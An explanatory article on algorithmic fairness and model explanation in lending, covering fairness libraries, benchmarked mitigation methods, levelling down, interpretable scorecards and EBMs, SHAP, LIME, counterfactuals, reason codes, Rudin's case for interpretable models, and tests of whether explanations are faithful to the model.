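All these tools treat the labels they are given as correct, and they require each person's group to be known or estimated. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, note that AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas focus on model development and offer less help with deciding what fairness should require. Methods also differ in whether they can handle several characteristics at once, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes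 standard information sheets that would list this for users.

Das and colleagues studied 204 public projects, which they found by searching GitHub for 13 fairness libraries in March 2025. About 71% were for learning or exploration. Of the 60 with a practical purpose, 50 relied on general-purpose functions, such as those that count false positives, and ten used group fairness measures directly. Projects that tried to reduce disparities intervened during training in 45% of cases, before training in 38% and after it in 17%.

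The researchers also analysed 4,212 posts about problems with the libraries. A third concerned datasets, and a fifth asked for opinions, for example on which method to use. Public projects may not resemble the private code of a bank or insurer. But Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, also found a gap between research and practice. They reviewed 95 studies and rated the proposed solutions' readiness for industry as low to medium.

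### How well the methods work

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight conventional methods on six prediction tasks, each with four types of model. One task was to predict whether an American earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. These are the results for four of the methods:

| Method | Point of intervention | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
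|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Correlation tuning | Before training | 84.5% | 13.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | During training | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Equalised odds | After training | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Reject option | After training | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |

Correlation tuning weakens the statistical link between group and label in the training data. The reject-option method changes decisions close to the threshold. Adversarial debiasing and the reject-option method nearly equalised selection rates but widened the gap in true positive rates. A team that measured only selection rates would have considered both methods successful.

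The best method also depended on the task. For predictions of reoffending from the COMPAS data, correlation tuning cut the racial gap in selection rates from 28.7 points to 8.0, while accuracy fell only from 64.6% to 64.3%. The equalised-odds method cut the gap to 2.4 points but lowered accuracy to 60.5%. Adversarial debiasing, which was very effective on selection rates in the income data, widened the gap between men and women in the COMPAS data from 28.4 points to 34.8. These results come from three widely used public datasets, with only three random splits of each, so they support testing several methods more than choosing one in advance.

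The benchmark also included large language models prompted with examples chosen to reduce bias. On average, the conventional methods had 11.1% higher accuracy and disparities about half as large. The main comparison used GPT-4o-mini, and a smaller check with four stronger models, including GPT-5, gave the same overall result. Newer models may do better, but on this evidence a company that already has a conventional credit model has little reason to replace it with a language model to improve fairness.

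Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) included reweighing in a larger set of experiments in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, and ran each experiment 20 times. Across 32 tasks, reweighing raised the disadvantaged group's average true positive rate from 60.5% to 66.1% and lowered the advantaged group's from 70.4% to 64.6%. On average, the disadvantaged group went from 9.9 points behind to 1.5 points ahead.

### Making one group worse off

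A lender can meet a limit on the gap in more than one way. The example lender could equalise true positive rates by refusing another 140 good payers in A, which would cut A's rate to 70% without helping anyone in B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and critics object that equality has no value when it only makes some people worse off.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies of image and text models in which fairness methods lowered performance for every group, or hurt the best-off group without helping the worst-off. But in tables of records like those a lender uses, they found that the disadvantaged group usually gained, though often at the advantaged group's expense. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's fell in 52% and rose in 7%.

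When places are limited, helping a disadvantaged group unavoidably causes some losses for others, because a job offered to one applicant isn't available to another. A lender with enough capital can approve more applicants from one group without rejecting more from another. Chen and colleagues applied the leading method only to the disadvantaged group. That group gained, the other lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. However, treating one group's applications differently could be disparate treatment, so lenders may not be able to use this approach.

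A simpler safeguard is to set a floor on each group's performance as well as a limit on the gap between groups. The lender could require, for instance, that no group's true positive rate fall by more than 1 point. It should also count the extra mistakes in the group it is trying to help. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61% of Chen and colleagues' combinations, which in lending means more loans to people who can't repay them.

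### Gains that disappear and harm to other groups

An improvement may not carry over to new people. If a lender adjusts its threshold using only 64 good payers in group B, it can match group A's true positive rate of 87.5% exactly in those records and still miss it by eight points among new applicants, just by chance. Test data can also be unrealistic. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies of language models had often used test sets with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. When Li and colleagues used realistic proportions instead, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. In Amsterdam, new disparities appeared during the live pilot of a reweighted welfare model.

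These failures are a reason to test on later records and to keep measuring after release. Mitigation may still be worthwhile, because the accuracy lost by making a model fairer can also shrink on new data, as it did in the monitor experiment.

Reducing one disparity can also enlarge another. Suppose a lender narrows a racial gap by relying less on card debt and more on years in the same job. Younger applicants may then lose out because they have had less time to build up a work history. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which correcting for one characteristic increased bias on others. Under its rules for Upstart, the monitor Relman Colfax would reject an alternative model that created a significant new disparity for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted another group's risk meaningfully less accurately. A team can apply the same rules to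 combinations such as older women if it has enough records.

### When to stop adjusting the model

Before trying any method, the team should set the largest gap it will accept and the most accuracy or profit it will give up. It should stop adjusting the model when no candidate meets both limits on new data without harming another group. It should stop sooner if it finds that the labels are wrong, because every method will then be working towards the wrong result. What to change next depends on why the gap remains:

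| What the team finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The recorded outcome is less accurate for one group | The target, or the way people record it |
| The model is much worse at telling good payers from bad in one group | The features, or the number of records from that group |
| Nobody knows how refused applicants would have done | The data, by approving a small random sample of them |
| Even a perfect model would leave too large a gap | The decision, such as the terms of the loan |

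Suppose the example lender will accept a gap of up to 5 points in true positive rates and a loss of up to 50 units of profit. Lowering everyone's threshold to 0.7 meets the limit on the gap but costs 95 units, and separate thresholds cost 75 and carry a legal risk. If the lender has found no better model, it should look for better data. The rent records in the earlier example would cut the gap to 7.5 points and raise profit by 60 units, which would leave room for a small cut in the common threshold.

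If the lender is concerned about approval rates instead, better data can't solve the whole problem, because even a perfect model would leave a 20-point gap. Smaller loans or a more flexible repayment schedule might raise the number of people in B who can repay, which no adjustment to the model can do.

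## Producing an explanation of a model's decision

People want different explanations of a lender's model. A developer wants to know how card debt affects scores in general, while a refused applicant wants to know what counted against them or what would have got them the loan. To provide these explanations, the lender can build a model that people can understand directly, or keep an opaque one and add a second calculation that describes it.

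### Models that people can read

Scorecards are the simplest option. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes them as linear models with few terms and whole-number weights. One of its examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds or subtracts a point for each of five facts, such as plus one for being aged 18 to 24 and minus one for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%.

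Software can choose the facts and the points by looking for the scorecard that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

If λ is 0.01, the software adds a term only when it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best whole-number points takes a lot of computation. Some teams instead round the weights of an ordinary regression, but Rudin warns that this tends to make the scorecard less accurate. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) uses boosting, which adds small models one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the others. For classification tasks, its scorecards needed 60% fewer rules on average than those from an existing method, AutoScore.

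An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is more flexible. It learns a curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads from the curves:

log-odds of repaying = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(card debt) + f₃(years in job) + …

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so 0 means 50%. The example lender's EBM might start at log-odds of 0.85, which is a 70% chance of repaying. One applicant gains 0.40 for income and 0.20 for years in the job but loses 0.90 for card debt. The total is 0.55, or 63%, which is below the lender's 80% threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. Without the loss for card debt, the total would be 1.45, or 81%. This explanation is exact because the model adds these same numbers to make its prediction.

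To learn the curves, the training algorithm fits a very small decision tree to one feature, fits another to the next feature to correct some of the remaining error, and cycles through the features many times. It then adds up each feature's trees to make that feature's curve. It can also look for pairs of features that together explain some of the remaining error, and add a grid of values for each pair.

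Developers can inspect the curves for mistakes. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because it didn't account for the aggressive care they usually receive. In an EBM, a doctor could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and ask why.

An EBM can be readable and still be long. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, trained EBMs on 24 real datasets and found that their curves and grids contained 2,278 separate values on average. A loan officer can easily look up the few that apply to one applicant, but checking them all takes a long time.

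### Shapley values and SHAP

If a model isn't a simple sum, the credit for a feature can depend on which other features are present. Take a model that gives a score of 0 to an applicant with neither a clean payment record nor long employment. A clean record alone scores 10, long employment alone scores 0, and both together score 30. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

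| Order of adding | Credit to clean record | Credit to long employment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record first | 10 − 0 = 10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Long employment first | 30 − 0 = 30 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

The two shares add up to 30, the whole difference between having both features and having neither. For n features, the Shapley value of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

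Here S runs through every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

With 17 features there are 131,072 sets of features to score, so a full calculation for every applicant is rarely practical. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, estimates the values by sampling some of the orders, or uses shortcuts suited to particular kinds of model.

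SHAP also needs a way to represent an absent feature, because most models can't run with a blank field. A common solution is to fill the field with values from a set of background records and average the resulting scores. The average score of those records is the baseline, and the Shapley values divide up the difference between it and the applicant's score. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), a study of loan defaults, used 200 training records as the background.

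The choice of baseline can change the main reason for a refusal. Consider a model that takes off 2 points for each $1,000 of card debt and adds 1 point for each $1,000 of income. For a simple model like this, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the background average. An applicant with $6,000 of debt and an income of $30,000 would get these results:

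| Background records | Average debt | Average income | Share for debt | Share for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $5,000 | $35,000 | −2 | −5 |
| Approved applicants | $2,000 | $36,000 | −8 | −6 |

Income is the main reason this person scored below the average applicant, but debt is the main reason they scored below the average approved applicant. Both explanations are correct. A refused applicant probably wants the second comparison, so the lender should choose the comparison group deliberately and record the choice.

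### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) describes how an opaque model behaves near one case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs each through the model, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

For example, a model gives an applicant with $5,000 of card debt a 70% chance of repaying. LIME tries four other amounts:

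| Card debt | Model's estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 82% | 0.02 |
| $4,000 | 78% | 0.78 |
| $6,000 | 62% | 0.78 |
| $9,000 | 58% | 0.02 |

The weights come from the formula exp(−d² ÷ σ²), where d is the distance from the original case and σ, here $2,000, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The best-fitting line drops by 6.6 percentage points for each extra $1,000 of debt. With equal weights it would drop by only 3.3 points, so the explanation depends on what the developer counts as close. A real run alters all the features at once and uses far more copies.

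LIME gives a slope, whereas a Shapley value is a share of the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. To compare them, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, multiply the slope by how far the applicant's value for that feature is from the average. If average debt were $3,000, this applicant's debt would account for a drop of about 13 points.

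Other methods describe the model as a whole. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much accuracy falls. To make a partial dependence plot for card debt, an analyst sets every applicant's debt to $1,000 and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this for $2,000 and so on. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend these plots over SHAP for showing the general effect of a feature. But the average can look flat when a feature raises the prediction for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this by drawing a separate line for each applicant.

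### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $5,000 less debt you would have been approved". Software finds one by searching for the set of inputs closest to the original that the model would approve.

There is usually more than one answer. Suppose the applicant from the baseline example is 10 points short, and the model also gives 1 point for each year in the current job. They could reach the threshold with $5,000 less debt, $10,000 more income, ten more years in the job, or a combination such as $3,000 less debt and $4,000 more income. Which of these is "closest" depends on how the developer compares a dollar of debt with a dollar of income or a year of work.

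The applicant may not be able to make a change that would reverse the model's decision. People can't choose their age, and few can quickly raise their income by a third. Changing one feature can also change another. If an applicant leaves a job they have held for four years for one that pays $10,000 more, they gain 10 points for income but lose 4 for time in the job, so the lender would still refuse them. A useful search therefore excludes features that people can't change, limits others to one direction, and accounts for features that change together. Even then, the lender may retrain its model before the applicant returns, so it should tell applicants whether it will still approve them if they make the suggested changes.

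Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that calculating it leaves out information outside the database. One applicant could pay off a debt with savings the lender doesn't know about, while another with the same file could not.

### Reason codes on a loan refusal

American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. They usually choose these from a list of standard statements called reason codes, such as "card balances too high". With a scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points with the maximum or with those of a typical approved applicant. With an opaque model, it can compute SHAP values, keep the features that lowered the score, group those that describe the same problem, rank the groups, and print the statement for each of the top few.

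Grouping related features can change which reason an explanation lists first. If income lowers an applicant's score by 5 points, total card balance by 4 and the share of the card limit in use by 3, income has the largest single effect. But the two card features together lower the score by 7, so a lender that groups them would list card debt first.

Reason codes can describe the model correctly and still mislead the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs by average SHAP value. The model relied more on the loan's grade, which already reflected the applicant's credit history. A notice based on the SHAP values would probably omit the default, even though it had affected the decision through the grade. A lender can prevent this by tracing composite features such as the grade back to the facts behind them.

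Short notices also leave out some of the factors behind a decision. Pratama and Tseng passed the four strongest factors for each applicant to a small language model, which wrote the explanation. On average, those four factors accounted for 72.3% of the total size of an applicant's SHAP values. A language model can also introduce errors that a fixed list of statements avoids.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

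Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that companies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions when they can, rather than opaque models with added explanations. Her main reason is that an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, people can't tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

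An explanation can also match a model's outputs while giving the wrong reasons. When ProPublica investigated COMPAS, it fitted a simple model to the tool's scores and found that race helped predict them. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model could use race even if COMPAS did not.

Opaque models can also make mistakes harder to catch. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A judge who can't see the calculation may not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to consider separately.

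The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against explanations that try to imitate the model. Shapley values instead divide up a score, and the division can be arithmetically correct but incomplete. In the earlier example, the values of 20 and 10 add up correctly but don't show that long employment earns nothing without a clean record. Rudin's concern still applies to anyone who takes the 10 points to mean that long employment would help by itself.

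Rudin also calls it a "myth" that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin also cites a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, with error rates similar to COMPAS's. This is weaker evidence because experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the best opaque machine-learning models can be.

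Rudin suggests banning opaque models from some high-stakes uses where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

The usual reply to Rudin is that opaque models predict better. Studies often test this with AUC, which in lending is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

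Plain linear models are often less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of models had an AUC 0.03 to 0.05 higher than linear models. Pratama and Tseng found a larger gap on 32,581 loan applications, where logistic regression, a standard linear method, had an AUC of 0.866 and a random forest had 0.940. Among 6,517 test applications, logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 good payers as defaulters, while the random forest flagged 44. Logistic regression also missed more defaults. But their regression gave each numerical feature a straight-line effect, and they didn't test an EBM.

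EBMs come much closer to opaque models in performance. On Krishnamoorthy's 24 datasets, which cover credit, marketing, health and pricing, their average AUC was 0.908. LightGBM and XGBoost, two leading methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.909 and 0.908. RuleFit, which produced much shorter models with about 133 terms, scored 0.900. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models from the same additive family as EBMs with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

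TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, is less favourable to EBMs. It uses Elo ratings, which predict how often one method will beat another. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1,254 for the best EBM setup and 1,410 for the best LightGBM setup, so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets. But Elo ratings don't show the size of each win. On average, the best method for each dataset had 20.6% less error than the EBM and 17.1% less than LightGBM, so LightGBM shared most of the EBM's shortfall.

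The strongest competition now comes from tabular foundation models, which are trained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables and can make predictions from a company's records without further training. The best of them scored 1,957 on TabArena. Their lead in lending is smaller. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. A foundation model came first with an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. The lead was larger when data were scarce. With 750 records, the foundation model scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673.

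A gain of 0.014 in AUC may change few decisions. Pratama and Tseng's most complex model beat their random forest by that much but caught only six more of 1,422 defaults and wrongly flagged four fewer good payers. This reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. A large lender might still want that saving but would have to weigh it against the work of explaining and checking an opaque model.

For ordinary business tables, accuracy is therefore a weak reason to choose boosted trees over an EBM, but a better reason to choose a foundation model, especially when a company has few records. However, a particular company can't choose a method from average results alone. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for classification. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation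 Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, then trying additive models and more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. A company that does this will also have the figures that Rudin's milder proposal would require.

### Matching the explanation to the audience

A company will usually need several kinds of explanation for the same model:

| Audience | Question | Suitable explanation |
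|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned something wrong? | EBM curves, or permutation importance and partial dependence plots, with SHAP values for the worst errors |
| Reviewer, such as a loan officer | What drove this score, and what does it leave out? | Scorecard points or EBM values, or SHAP values with a stated baseline, plus a list of the model's inputs |
| Affected person | Why was I refused, and what can I do? | Reason codes in plain language, with a counterfactual limited to changes the person can make |
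| Auditor | Can I reproduce the decision and check the reasons given? | The full interpretable model, or access to run the opaque one, with the saved inputs, baseline and explanation settings |

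## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

An explanation that attributes a refused loan to card debt sounds plausible even if the model relied on something else, so a company has to check its explanations against the model.

### When one feature copies another

Suppose a lender's model uses only postcode. Everyone in the north of a city belongs to one ethnic group and everyone in the south to another, so ethnicity and postcode are perfectly correlated. The model gives northern applicants 60 points and southern applicants 80. Half the applicants live in each area, so the average score is 70, and a northern applicant's Shapley values must add up to −10 points.

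The split depends on how the method handles an absent feature. Interventional Shapley values replace it with values from other applicants and ignore any link between features. Changing the ethnicity field alone never changes the score, so ethnicity gets no credit. Conditional Shapley values use the average score of applicants who share the features already known. Postcode can be inferred from ethnicity here, so whichever feature is added first accounts for all 10 points. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 5 points.

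| Version of Shapley values | Postcode | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −10 | 0 |
| Conditional | −5 | −5 |

The model is the same in both rows, and the northern group scores 20 points lower either way. An attribution of zero therefore does not show that a model is free of discrimination. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a counterexample in which the protected feature is the square of the only feature the model uses. To find out whether a model disadvantages a group, a lender has to compare the model's decisions and errors across groups.

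Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22, because each has serious problems. Conditional values depend on which features the auditor includes, so two auditors could get different results from the same model. Suppose the model also takes off 8 points for the applicant's income, which is unrelated to postcode. If an auditor analyses only postcode and income, postcode is the main reason for the low score, at −10. Adding the unused ethnicity column splits those 10 points in two, and income becomes the main reason.

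Interventional values avoid this problem but test the model on applicants who can't exist. An applicant might ask for $20,000 on an income of $40,000, a loan-to-income ratio of 50%. Replacing that ratio with another applicant's 10% makes the three figures inconsistent. The training data contained no such case, yet the model's output for it affects the explanation of the real one.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on its use. They found that one version worked better for credit risk and another for biological discovery. For a refusal notice, the interventional version seems better because it credits only features the model uses. Someone looking for proxies may learn more from the conditional version, which can reveal hidden dependencies between features, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature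 attributions* (2022).

### Reasons that change after retraining

Correlated features also cause trouble when a model can use either of them. If salary and bonus predict repayment equally well, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on salary, and the next a model that relies mostly on bonus. A ranking that matches each model must then change between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order.

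They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. Among the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on which model the lender consulted. A real set of 32,581 loans also had correlated features, but no pair was unstable, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. Of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair whose order of importance flipped in more than 10% of retrained models.

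The paper recommends averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. The averaged reasons are stable, but they may not describe the one model that made the decision. Grouping the features is simpler for a lender, since "income too low" would be accurate whether the model relied on salary or bonus. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also favours groups. It shows that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with one set of correlated features.

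### Methods that disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. To judge whether explanations agreed, the data scientists looked mainly at whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect.

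The researchers developed measures of these concerns. For example, if one method ranks debt, income and age highest, and another ranks income, debt and years in the job highest, they share two of their top three features but place neither in the same position. They compared six methods on four datasets covering defendants, loans, news articles and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with large regions.

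In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it appeared. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation that people expect may hide a mistake in the model. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two used a measure of faithfulness.

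Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. If a model adds 1 point for every $1,000 of income, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a Shapley value of 0 for income, while LIME would give a slope of 1 point per $1,000. Both are correct, but only the slope shows that earning more would help the applicant.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed how far this problem goes. They asked whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution can work out how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their main theorem has three conditions:

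- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is also linear, so when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as most neural networks are.
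- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question.

Suppose two models score applicants using only income. Both give 50 points at $40,000 and average 60 points across the baseline data. Just above $40,000, the first model's score rises with income and the second's falls. Because the attribution method is complete, income's attribution must be 50 − 60 = −10 in both cases. An applicant told that income lowered their score by 10 points can't tell from this attribution whether a pay rise would help.

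For any rule that relies on the attribution alone, the theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's chance of detecting a behaviour, such as a score that falls with income, when the model has it. Specificity is its chance of ruling the behaviour out when the model doesn't have it. Each is the lowest such chance across all the models considered. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

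A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, which many lenders use. All the methods answer both questions correctly for a linear model.

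The theorem doesn't say that Shapley values divide up a score wrongly. It says they can't reliably answer "what if" questions, which a company can answer by changing the input and running the model again. When this method checks whether one feature affects the output, it never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is:

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is the range of changes to the feature, L is the steepest slope the model can have and n is the number of random trials. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. The number of trials needed grows quickly when features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features. But rerunning the model for the few features in a refusal notice takes little computation.

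### Explanations that depend on data preparation

Companies often sort a number such as age into bins before giving it to a model. Patel (2026) tested how this affects SHAP and LIME in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten bins, did this in two ways, and compared explanations for the same 120 people.

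SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so Patel first measured how much their explanations varied when only the random seed changed. The change in SHAP's attribution for age was 2.4 to 59 times as large as this noise across all six versions of the binning. LIME's change exceeded its noise in only two versions, partly because LIME was noisier.

The model's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same but SHAP's figure for age changed by more than noise would normally explain. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were usually identical. A notice that lists the main reasons would therefore be less affected by this kind of change than one that states how much each reason counted.

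The change in SHAP's figures may be correct. With three equal-width bins, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41, so it had different information. Shapley values must also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so they have to change when the prediction does.

Scores for explanation quality need similar care. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets and three types of model. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures how much the prediction changes. One faithfulness score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether changing the features with the largest attributions affects the prediction most. Average scores for groups of models ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for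 ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for SHAP, and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME.

Ablation's lead is weak evidence of its quality, because the score is based on almost the same calculation as the method. The three methods were about equal on another measure, which removes features one after another in order of importance.

Pereira and colleagues found that LIME's explanations usually changed least when they altered the inputs slightly, whereas Patel found LIME less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. The studies measured different kinds of stability and used different settings. Pereira and colleagues took 200 samples per explanation, while Patel took 1,500 for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. A company can't assume that either ranking will hold for its own model and settings.

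### When a language model writes the reasons

Pratama and Tseng audited one of the explanations that their small language model wrote from a loan applicant's attributions. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. These are four of the attributions, with the language model's account of each:

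| Factor | Attribution | Language model's account |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33 (raises risk) | Not mentioned |
| Venture loan | −0.07 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.06 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.01 (lowers risk) | Raises risk |

The text read well and gave the right risk level, but it reversed the direction of three factors' effects and left out the biggest factor. The researchers suspect that the language model relied on general associations about lending, for example that ventures are risky, instead of the numbers it was given. One case can't establish an error rate, and the model had only 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but this one made them even though the prompt instructed it to stick to the factors supplied.

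Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks on the finished text. It must include no factor that wasn't supplied, give the right direction for each factor, and include the most important one. If the text fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. These checks would have caught all the errors in this case.

An explanation that passes the checks can still be unfaithful to the credit model, because the checks only compare the text with the attributions. Here the attributions were an average of SHAP and LIME results. Across the applicants studied, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Income was especially hard to describe in general terms, because it raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the others.

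### Four tests and what they miss

A team can test its explanations in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

**The team should repeat the explanation with new random seeds and baselines.** They should keep the model fixed at first, so that any change comes from the explanation method. When Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times, using 50 background records each time, 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the runs. Using 200 records cut this to 4%. After they retrained the network 20 times, the figure was 87%, so most of the instability came from the model. The team should then try other reasonable baselines and see whether the main reason changes. This test can miss an explanation that is wrong every time. In the postcode example, interventional values would give ethnicity zero credit on every run.

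The team should compare LIME and SHAP by their top features, the order of those features, and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, since the raw numbers from the two methods have different meanings. Cases where the methods disagree need a closer look. Agreement is limited evidence that an explanation is true to the model, because both methods test the model on altered records and can make the same mistake.

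**One test is to remove the features the explanation names as important.** The team replaces the top few features with typical values and checks that the prediction changes more than it does when randomly chosen features are replaced. This can miss features when any one of them has the same effect as all of them together. Suppose a model takes off 20 points for a past default, a court judgment or both, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both raises it by 20 points. Replacing values can also create combinations that no real applicant could have. Retraining without a feature doesn't show whether the original model used it, because a model retrained without postcode could use ethnicity instead and make the same predictions.

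**A team can test an explanation method on a model whose logic is known.** The team writes a simple formula, applies it to the company's real records and checks whether the method recovers the formula. Real records are important because they contain the correlations that make explanation difficult. The formula should include at least one threshold and one pair of features whose effects depend on each other, since a purely linear formula is too easy a test. Success doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a more complicated model.

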